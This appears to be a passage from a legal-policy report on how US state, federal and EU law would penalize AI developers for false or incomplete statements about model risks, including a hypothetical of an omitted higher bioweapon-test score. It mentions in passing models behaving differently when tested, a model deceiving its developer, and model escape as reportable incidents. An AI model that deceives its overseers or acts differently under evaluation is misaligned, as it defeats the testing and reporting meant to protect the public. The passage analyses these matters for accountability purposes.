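They would have had some evidence, though. At least two of the lawyers who received the draft knew about the dragging, and one of them knew NHTSA had not seen it on the call. That makes the one-day report look worse than the ten-day report, which seems to have resulted from a misread message. But failing to add a known fact to a form is not the same as leaving it out to influence an investigation, and a jury might well have blamed haste or poor supervision.

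Waiting to be asked may also have seemed normal to the people involved. In notes on the investigation, Luu argues that the conduct it condemned is common in the tech industry and probably more open than the conduct of most major tech companies. If that is right, AI developers could easily make the same mistake in their first mandatory reports.

### Why a test result would be harder to prosecute

An AI developer accused of understating a model's dangerous capability can argue that its test was reasonable, because a pre-release test result is usually an estimate that depends on how the test was run. Cruise had no comparable argument about the dragging, which was a past event. A 45-second video showed the robotaxi moving with a person underneath it.

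People outside Cruise could also contradict its account. City officials saw the video, and the DMV learned about the second movement from another agency. A local politician told *Forbes* about the dragging within days. When a developer tests an unreleased model on its own computers, the only people who know about a worse result may be inside the company.

Finally, the law specified when Cruise had to report, to whom, and what to include. A developer that publishes a reassuring test score before release may have no duty to report to a federal agency, and no agency may have a decision pending. Prosecutors would then lack both the duty and the official matter that made Cruise's incomplete report a crime. Newer laws require AI developers to report certain safety incidents, and a false report under those laws would be much closer to what Cruise did than a misleading test score.

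## State and European AI disclosure laws: what they forbid and how they punish

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that penalizes AI developers for giving false information about their models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on January 1, 2027. The EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. These laws let authorities penalize a lie about an AI model without relying on a statute written for conspiracies or aircraft parts, but none of them makes the lie a crime.

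### What SB 53 forbids

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, contains two bans:

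- No frontier developer may make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk.
- No large frontier developer may make such a statement about whether it is following its safety framework, the rules it must publish for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk.

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, which depends on how serious the violation was and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under it. Because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, the attorney general might sue under California's general law against unlawful business practices, where the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation.

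"Catastrophic risk" covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Magellan's faulty lead tests affected patients one at a time, so a developer that hid a similar fault in a medical AI model would probably fall outside the ban, however many patients received wrong results.

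The word "misleading" makes SB 53 broader than the federal false-statement offence. In the earlier example, a developer reports only the lower of two scores on a hacking test. The score is real, so after *Thompson* a federal false-statement charge would be difficult. Even under SB 53, the developer could argue that the score wasn't about catastrophic risk, because the test measured how well the model helps a human hacker. The attorney general might have a stronger case under the ban on misstating compliance. If the developer's safety framework used the test score to decide whether a model was dangerous, the developer could hardly claim to have followed it while ignoring the higher score.

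### The good-faith exception

Neither ban applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The exception protects a developer that tests a model carefully, reports the result and later learns that the test missed something. Because the statement must meet both conditions, the exception doesn't protect a developer that sincerely believed its statement but had no reasonable basis for it.

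Under SB 53, the attorney general could argue that a company acts unreasonably when it describes a model's dangerous capabilities without asking the people who test them. This is much easier than proving that someone willfully lied, so it does much to solve the problem of divided knowledge, in which a policy team unknowingly gives a regulator an outdated test result and no one has lied.

The exception also gives developers less reason to avoid checking whether their models behave differently during tests. Researchers and developers have published so much about this problem that a court might find it unreasonable to report a reassuring score without checking.

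Whether the exception protects a statement depends on the circumstances when the company makes it. Boeing's 2015 briefing about MCAS was accurate at the time, so the exception would have protected it, and SB 53 contains no general duty to correct a statement that later becomes false. The emails Forkner sent after he learned of MCAS's wider range would have been new statements, which the exception would not have protected. A developer must also publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model, so a major change would often require it to make new statements.

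How much the exception protects developers is still uncertain. SB 53 does not specify who has to prove good faith, and no court is known to have ruled on the point. The exception also applies only to the two bans, and SB 53 separately penalizes a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. The attorney general could argue that a report omitting a required test result is not compliant, and that good faith is then no defence. That argument would be fair if the result were missing altogether, but it would look like a way around the exception if the developer had included the result and described it wrongly.

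### How lawmakers softened the bill

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, lists the good-faith exception among changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They removed the requirement that developers publish their assessments of the models they use internally. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

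SB 53 is a milder version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. For a first violation, the earlier bill would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million.

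### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced nearly the whole act. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats SB 53's two bans and good-faith exception almost word for word.

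The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again only from large frontier developers. These limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) states that private citizens cannot sue under the act.

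The amendment also changed what the attorney general has to prove. The original act banned "knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in required documents", according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The new version does not require knowledge and covers statements outside the required documents, but it excuses reasonable mistakes and no longer mentions omissions. Overall, these changes probably help the attorney general, because knowledge was the hardest thing to prove against Forkner and the law still covers omissions that make a statement misleading.

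Unlike California, New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office can write rules and require more reporting than the act does. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement listing their owners, addresses and contacts, and the office can fine them $1,000 for each day they leave false information in it uncorrected. Under the act's definition of the statement, this smaller fine applies to false corporate details, not to false claims about what a model can do.

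### The EU's fines for misleading information

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Providers must keep technical documentation, including the results of evaluations, and hand it over when the European Commission's AI Office asks for it. Under Article 91, the Commission can also request any further information it needs to check whether a provider is complying. If the provider supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of €300 million. (A lower maximum in the Act, 1 percent or €7.5 million, is for misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems.)

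European law has no good-faith exception, but the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful company that turns out to be wrong has a defence there too. Unlike the state laws, it also covers incomplete answers, so a provider can be fined for leaving out requested information even if the omission misleads nobody. The Commission must specify in its request what information it wants, which should make omissions easier to prove, as NHTSA's reporting instructions did in the Cruise case.

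The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the power to impose fines took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would have delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not the power to impose fines.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
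|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be penalized | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models |
| False information covered | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the safety framework | The same | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to the Commission |
| Protection for honest mistakes | Statement made in good faith and reasonable | The same | No fine without intent or negligence |
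| Who enforces it | State attorney general, in court | State attorney general, in court | European Commission, with appeal to the EU's courts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Fines since August 2, 2026 |

### System cards, confidential summaries and incident reports

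A developer makes different kinds of statements under these laws, and the bans do not cover them equally well.

The state laws cover public system cards best. When a large frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Both state bans cover false statements in the card, as well as false statements that no law required, such as those in a blog post about a model's safety. The EU's fine for misleading information does not directly cover a public card, because the card is addressed to the public, not the Commission. The fine would cover the same false results if the company sent them in answer to a Commission request.

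Large frontier developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the new office in New York. The bans cover these summaries too, because they are not limited to public statements. A lie in a summary would be much harder to detect, though, because nobody outside the developer can test an internal model and the summary is exempt from public-records requests.

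Employees may therefore be the only people who can reveal a false summary. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against risk staff who report violations to the attorney general. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any officer or director a report accuses. In a later case, those records could show what senior managers knew and when. Prosecutors had no such evidence against anyone above Boeing's technical pilots.

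Incident reports have the weakest protection against false statements. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) write in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that New York explicitly prohibits false or misleading statements in these reports. But the act is less clear, because it has no separate ban for incident reports. A false report breaks the general ban only if it is about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it.

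Some incidents meet that test by definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But if a developer loses control of a model and one person dies, the developer must report the incident, yet a lie about it might not concern a risk to more than 50 people. The attorney general could argue that losing control of a model always bears on how the developer manages catastrophic risk, or that a false report does not count as reporting the incident at all. Both arguments are reasonable, but lawmakers could have settled the question by adding one sentence to the law.

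Another weakness of the state laws is that they require less detail in incident reports than NHTSA demanded from Cruise. A developer must give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. A developer that reported a model's escape but left out what the model did next could more easily claim to have complied. Cruise also had to file a second report after ten days, whereas a developer that learns more about an incident "may" amend its report but does not have to. In the EU, providers of the most capable models must report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, so a misleading report could breach that duty.

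All these documents can also be used against a developer in other cases. Pao and colleagues give the example of a transparency report describing an incident-reporting system that covers one family of models. If the chief executive then tells investors that the system covers everything customers build on those models, the investors can cite the report to contradict the claim.

### Why the penalties are not criminal

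The state penalties are civil, so nobody is convicted or goes to prison. The attorney general usually only has to show that a violation was more likely than not. The EU's fines are administrative, so the Commission imposes them itself and the company can challenge them in court afterwards.

Supporters of this approach can argue that the science is uncertain. Two competent teams can test the same model and disagree about whether it could help someone make a weapon. If researchers could be prosecuted over such a judgment, lawyers would edit every system card and probably cut the tentative warnings that outsiders most need to see. Developers might also run fewer tests. The Assembly committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, which depends on companies being willing to write things down.

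Scientific uncertainty is a reason to protect honest mistakes, but a crime limited to knowing lies would still protect them. A developer that invents a test result is not taking part in a scientific disagreement. The civil laws penalize only the company, so an employee who deliberately falsifies a result faces no penalty under them, whereas criminal charges sent two Volkswagen employees to prison. Investigators in a civil case cannot use a grand jury or search warrants. The state penalties may also be too small to deter companies this large.

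The worry that penalties will discourage candour is most persuasive for incident reports and confidential summaries, where governments want early, rough information. It is much less persuasive for a public assurance that a model is safe, because the company can word it as cautiously as it likes. Civil penalties for careless statements and a narrowly defined crime of deliberate lying would work well together. The state laws leave room for both because their duties add to those under other laws.

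### California's crime of concealing a danger

California already makes it a crime to withhold some dangers from a safety regulator, though the law punishes silence rather than false statements. Under Section 387 of its Penal Code, which dates from 1990, a company or responsible manager commits the crime by knowing of a "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice and knowingly failing to report it to the state's workplace-safety division and warn affected employees. They have 15 days to do so, or must act immediately if someone is at imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. A manager can receive up to three years in custody, and a company can be fined up to $1 million.

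Several of its terms fit AI well. A "product" can be an intangible good or a service, so a prosecutor would not face the problem O'Connor found with MCAS and aircraft parts. A "manager" can be someone with authority over research or testing, which would include a head of evaluations. "Actual knowledge" requires only that the manager have information that would convince a reasonable person in the same position that the danger exists.

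Normal or reasonably foreseeable use of the product must create a "substantial probability" of death, great bodily harm or serious exposure to a hazardous substance. This requirement also fits AI badly, because the worst AI risks are usually described as unlikely but enormous. If one user in ten million could use a model to start an epidemic, a court might well not call that a substantial probability.

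The danger must also fall under the regulatory authority of an agency on a fixed list. The FAA, NHTSA and the FDA are on it, so section 387 could apply to an AI model that steers a car or reads medical scans. California's Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, and neither is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The Consumer Product Safety Commission is on the list, but it is doubtful that a chatbot is a consumer product under its jurisdiction. A prosecution over a general-purpose model would therefore probably fail before anyone had to decide what the company knew. Lawmakers could add an agency to the list, but the probability requirement would remain.

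### The free-speech challenge

A lawsuit over another California law, AB 2013, could weaken SB 53 and the RAISE Act. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, destroys its trade secrets and is too vague, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The speech argument most threatens other disclosure laws, because it depends little on what AB 2013 requires.

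The outcome may turn on how strictly the court reviews the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

- **Strict scrutiny** requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Few laws survive it.
- **The *Central Hudson* test** is for commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
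- **The *Zauderer* test** is the most lenient. It allows a state to require purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures that are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California denied xAI's request to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, because customers could use them to compare models. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, reasoning that the case was far removed from the misleading advertisements that gave rise to *Zauderer*. He left for later the question of whether California had asked for more than it needed. He also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure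 law*, 2026).

On appeal, xAI argued that California's only asserted interest was "consumer curiosity" and that this was not enough to justify compelling speech (MLex, *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026). California's attorney general answered that facts that help people choose between products are "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The company put its case to the Ninth Circuit on November 18, 2026, and the court had published no decision by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

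A ruling on climate disclosure may be a better guide to SB 53's prospects. On November 9, 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the panel held that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment: reporting indirect emissions from sources a company does not own or control, and reporting climate-related financial risks.

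SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk look uncomfortably similar to those climate-risk reports. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California law that required online services to report their products' risks to children, because it made businesses give opinions about harmful content. In SB 53's favour, developers assess risk under their own frameworks, and the state does not tell them what to conclude. In 2024, when the Ninth Circuit blocked another law on social media companies' content moderation, it suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. A requirement to publish a framework and test scores therefore has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than one to judge how dangerous a model is. Reports of past incidents should be easier still to defend, since they mostly concern facts.

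The bans on false statements raise a different problem because they restrict speech instead of compelling it. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and a court would probably treat a system card for a product on sale as commercial. An executive's essay about the future of AI is harder to classify, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. If courts upheld the bans but struck down the duties to publish, developers could avoid liability simply by publishing nothing about catastrophic risk.

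## When a false statement about an AI model would be a US federal crime

An AI developer that lied about its models to a California agency would probably not commit a federal crime. The law against conspiracy to defraud the United States protects the work of federal agencies, and the false-statement offence covers only matters within federal jurisdiction. Lies to state bodies can qualify when federal money or rules are involved, but California's SB 53 does not carry out a federal program. A false risk summary sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services would therefore be a matter for the state's attorney general.

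The same summary could support a federal charge if the developer also sent it to a federal agency. As of December 2026, developers discuss the safety of their models with federal agencies mostly by choice, which raises the question of whether the law covers voluntary statements.

### Voluntary dealings with federal agencies

A statement can fall within federal jurisdiction even if nobody required it. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man whose wife had left him lied to two federal agencies in the hope that they would find her. He told the FBI that she had been kidnapped and the Secret Service that she was plotting to kill the president. The Supreme Court held that both lies were within the agencies' jurisdiction because investigating such reports was part of their authorized work, even though neither agency could decide anyone's legal rights.

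AI developers' most regular contact with the federal government is through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to it since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in the spring of 2026 to do the same, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. The companies can withdraw at any time. CAISI had no statutory basis and no power to block a release or make a company disclose anything.

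A lie to CAISI could influence its decisions even though it has no power over a model's release. The government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to lead national-security assessments of models, and CAISI has to decide which abilities to test and how thoroughly. If a company falsely told it that internal tests had found no hacking ability, evaluators might spend their time on something else. A defence lawyer would argue that CAISI makes no decision a lie could influence because it has no power over releases, but this argument is weak. Congress could weaken it further by writing CAISI's duties into law. A House committee approved a bill to do so in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

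A developer probably breaks no duty by staying silent about a worrying result, because no statute requires developers to tell CAISI anything. A developer would take a bigger risk by misidentifying the model it gives CAISI. Companies often submit versions with reduced safeguards so that evaluators can look for dangerous abilities. If a company described a weaker model as the one it planned to release, prosecutors could compare the two model files, which would be much easier than arguing about a test score.

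Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 created a second point of contact, a voluntary review of up to 30 days in which the government can examine an advanced model before its release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) wrote that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and that as of late June the government had not published the review's procedures or definitions.

A false statement in such a review would very likely fall within federal jurisdiction, since the president assigned the work. It could also influence what officials ask a company to do about a model's release. HSF Kramer cites press reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organizations, while officials evaluated security concerns. Officials might not make such a request if a company had falsely assured them that its model could not find serious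 software flaws. The lie would not be immaterial just because the company could refuse the request.

The Commerce Department's dealings with Anthropic that June came closest to ordinary regulation. On June 12, after reports that users could override the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no way to restrict access to US citizens only, so it disabled both models worldwide. According to HSF Kramer, the department allowed a limited set of vetted users to access Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

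For those 18 days, the department had a decision pending about specific Anthropic models, and the company was working with officials to resolve their concerns. A false claim about the safeguards could have influenced when the controls ended. There is no sign that Anthropic made one.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids false or misleading statements to the Commerce Department in connection with certain export matters, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Where the act applies, prosecutors could bring charges over a half-truth about a model's safeguards without having to prove it was literally false.

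Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to the models, sued over the department's directive. Even if a court found the directive unlawful, a developer that had lied to get it lifted could not count on that ruling as a defence, because of *Bryson*, the union-affidavit case.

Frequent informal contact can help a defendant, though. Just Security describes the 2014 prosecution of FedEx for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents. The agents had been in regular contact with FedEx but had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. Prosecutors did not explain why they dropped the case. An AI developer accused of hiding a result would similarly search its calls and emails with CAISI for evidence that officials already knew and had not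 objected.

### What the FRONTIER Act would forbid

A bill in Congress would require many of these disclosures. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed it on July 23, 2026, and its five original cosponsors include a Democrat, Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Section 4(d) of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a frontier developer to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. The report would have to cover the results of every catastrophic-risk assessment the developer carried out under its safety framework. Section 4(e) would forbid the developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" anything the report must cover, with the same good-faith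 exception as SB 53.

This ban is narrower than California's in that it requires knowledge and covers only the published report. But the inaccuracy would not have to be material or concern catastrophic risk, and the words "false impression" clearly cover half-truths.

The good-faith exception adds little to section 4(e). The ban covers only statements that a developer knows are inaccurate, so it already excludes honest mistakes. The exception might still protect a deliberate simplification, such as a rounded score.

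Violating section 4 would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. A false report left on a company's website for 30 days could cost the company $30 million, although it would argue that it made the statement only once. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports under the bill.

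Other provisions of the U.S. House bill apply only to very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess how well they manage catastrophic risk, then send the Commerce Department a report on its findings. Section 5(p) would penalize a material misrepresentation or omission in that report. Because the section mentions neither knowledge nor good faith, a careless error might be enough to violate it. Section 5(o) would forbid the outside assessor to knowingly misrepresent anything material. An assessor that did so would risk losing its licence, but the bill sets no fine.

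The bill's only criminal penalty, up to ten years in prison, is for willfully violating an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An executive who lied to prevent an order would have to be charged under some other law.

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with such laws. These states probably could no longer enforce the laws' disclosure duties or bans on false statements about catastrophic risk, though a state could argue that a ban on lying isn't a new obligation. States would keep general laws that don't target AI developers, such as consumer-protection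 laws and the California law that makes concealing a danger a crime.

That trade would weaken the law against careless statements, which SB 53 can penalize but section 4(e) cannot. It could still make deliberate lies riskier, because developers would have to send much more information to a federal agency.

The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee to consider the bill in September and to add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There has been no known House vote on the FRONTIER Act since then. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress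 ends in early January 2027.

### How mandatory filings would widen existing crimes

If the bill passed, the false-statement and conspiracy offences would cover far more of what developers say, even though the wording of the offences would not change. Under the House text, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The false-statement offence would cover lies in either document, but Section 4(e) would not.

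The bill would also create a duty to disclose, which CAISI's voluntary agreements lack. A developer that hid an assessment result could then be guilty of concealment, even if everything it reported was true. A similar duty to disclose helped prosecutors in the Cruise case.

Materiality would be easier to prove too. An Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review every incident report and risk summary that a developer filed, and the Secretary could suspend a model. A false summary could influence that decision even if no emergency order followed. Prosecutors using the defraud clause could also specify what work was obstructed, as they did in the Boeing case with the FAA evaluators' choice of training level.

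The outside assessor's lead official would have to certify that the assessment report was accurate and omitted nothing material. If that official knew of an omission, the signature would be strong evidence that they had personally made a false statement to the government. The bill does not require the developer's executives to sign anything similar, although they are more likely to know about an unreported test.

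The published model report might be the hardest document to use in a federal prosecution, because the developer would post it on its own website and would normally send the department a copy only if it had redacted something. Prosecutors would argue that a report required by federal law is within federal jurisdiction wherever the company publishes it. They would probably be right, since section 1001 does not specify who must receive a false statement. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring developers to file every report with the department.

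### One model with two test scores

A hypothetical case shows how the offences would apply. A developer tests a new model on tasks related to making dangerous viruses, and the model completes 22 percent of them. A second team gives the model better tools and more attempts, and trains it not to refuse. The model then completes 61 percent. During a voluntary federal review, the company sends CAISI a report stating that the model completed 22 percent of the tasks. The report doesn't mention the second run.

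The result depends on what the report's author knew and how the report described the test. The table compares three versions of the case. In the first, the author knew about the 61 percent score and agreed with a colleague to leave it out so that officials would not ask for a delay. In the second, the author did not know about the second run. In the third, the author knew about it but wrote that the 22 percent score came from a first run with one attempt per task, no extra tools and no effort to overcome refusals. The last two rows assume that the company also sent the report to California or published it under the FRONTIER Act.

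| | Author knew | Author did not know | Method disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Strong if messages show the plan | No offence by the author | Weak |
| False-statement offence | Uncertain | No offence by the author | Very weak |
| SB 53 (civil) | Likely violation | Depends on whether the company acted reasonably | Arguable |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted (civil) | Likely violation of the ban and the duty to report results | Likely violation of the duty to report results only | Likely violation of the duty to report results |

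If the author knew about the second score, the false-statement charge is uncertain because the model did complete 22 percent of the tasks in the first run. After *Thompson*, prosecutors would look for context that made the figure false. If CAISI had asked for the model's highest score, for example, 22 percent would be a false answer. Writing that the model could complete *only* 22 percent would also be false. Without a question or wording like that, prosecutors would have to argue that the report was fraudulent even though it was literally true, or find a duty to disclose the second score.

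Conspiracy fits the first version better because dishonest means are enough. The defence would argue that leaving out the score was lawful silence. Prosecutors would reply that the company chose to give officials a number and knew it would mislead them. They would also have to prove that the colleague took part, because an author who acted alone could not be guilty of conspiracy.

An author who had never heard of the second run lacked the knowledge that both federal offences require. The company probably would not be convicted either, unless another employee knew about both the score and the report and let the report go out uncorrected. California could still ask why nobody had checked with the second team. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could owe a penalty for leaving out a required result even if nobody had lied.

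Disclosing the method helps because an evaluator who reads that the model had one attempt and no extra tools will know that it might do better with more. But disclosure would not excuse also claiming that the company had found no evidence of greater ability. A jury might also wonder why the author explained the weaker test so carefully and never mentioned the stronger one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that ran both tests under its safety framework would still have to report the score from the stronger test. A company could try to avoid that duty by treating its most demanding tests as research outside the framework, so regulators would need to define carefully which tests the framework covers.

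### Why capability claims are harder to prove false than a speed range

Boeing's engineers could establish that MCAS activated at Mach 0.2, but no single measurement establishes what an AI model can do. The scores of 22 and 61 percent are accurate results of different tests, and experts could disagree about which better represents the danger. One might argue that few attackers could match the second team's tools and training, and another that a determined attacker would do better still.

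Repeating a test might not settle the matter either, because generative AI models may respond differently to the same input, as Just Security points out. If prosecutors reran the company's first test and the model scored 35 percent, that would not prove the company invented the 22 percent it reported.

Many safety statements are forecasts or opinions. A developer might write that it does not expect its model to give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Prosecutors would have to establish what "novice" and "meaningful" meant, then prove what the developer actually expected. The FRONTIER Act would add another vague standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Prosecutors would find it very hard to prove that a developer lied when it claimed to meet that standard.

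However, an opinion can mislead people about the facts behind it. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court considered opinions in the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It held that an opinion can be misleading if it omits facts about how the company formed it that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a company might say it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a developer that says it believes a model poses little biological risk, but omits the 61 percent score, may mislead readers about its grounds for that belief.

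The Court said in *Omnicare* that an opinion is not necessarily misleading just because the company knew a fact that weighed against it. A developer with twenty reassuring results and one ambiguous result would therefore have a reasonable defence. *Omnicare* was a civil case under a statute that expressly covers misleading omissions, so it does not extend section 1001. Its reasoning is more useful for the conspiracy offence and the state bans on misleading statements.

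Prosecutors would do better to focus on whether the company ran a second test, when it got the score and who received it, rather than on how dangerous the model is. Company records can establish those facts about as clearly as engineering records could establish MCAS's speed range. Just Security argues that the unpredictability of generative AI may shield developers from criminal liability for harm their models cause. Unpredictability is a much weaker excuse for misreporting a test, because the developer knows the score was 61 percent once the test is over, even if it could not have predicted that result.

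### AI companies accused of deceiving investors

Federal prosecutors have charged executives with lying to investors about AI companies. In April 2025, they charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger had told investors that the app used AI to complete online purchases automatically. According to the indictment, its automation rate was effectively zero, and workers overseas were completing the purchases by hand.

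A year later, prosecutors charged Harish Chidambaran and Farhan Naqvi, the former chief executive and former chief financial officer of iLearningEngines, which sold what it described as an AI platform for training and education. The ten-count indictment, summarized in the law firm Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), accuses them of inventing customers and routing investors' and lenders' money through those customers so that it looked like revenue. Prosecutors allege that at least 90 percent of the roughly $421 million in revenue the company reported for 2023 was fabricated.

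The Saniger case is closer than the iLearningEngines case to a false claim about a model's abilities. Debevoise notes that the conduct charged in the iLearningEngines case did not concern AI, even though prosecutors said the executives had exploited excitement about it. Prosecutors in both cases can avoid the disputes that surround a hazard test, because they can count the purchases Saniger's software completed without human help and check whether iLearningEngines' customers existed.

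The law is also more settled when investors are deceived. They part with money, so prosecutors avoid the property problem that complicated the case against Forkner. The main federal rule against securities fraud expressly covers half-truths, but the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not violate that part of the rule. A public company's lies can also fall directly within federal jurisdiction because it must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The iLearningEngines indictment alleges that the company included false financial statements in one of those filings.

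But investor-fraud law does not fit every lie about AI safety. Executives usually deceive investors by exaggerating what their technology can do, while a developer worried about regulators has a reason to understate it. Some investors might be pleased to learn that a model scored 61 percent on a difficult scientific test, so prosecutors would have to show that the hidden score mattered to the company's value, perhaps because it could delay a release or lead the government to restrict the model. The export controls of June 2026 make that easier to argue because they led Anthropic to disable a newly released product worldwide.

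## Disputed safety statements by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

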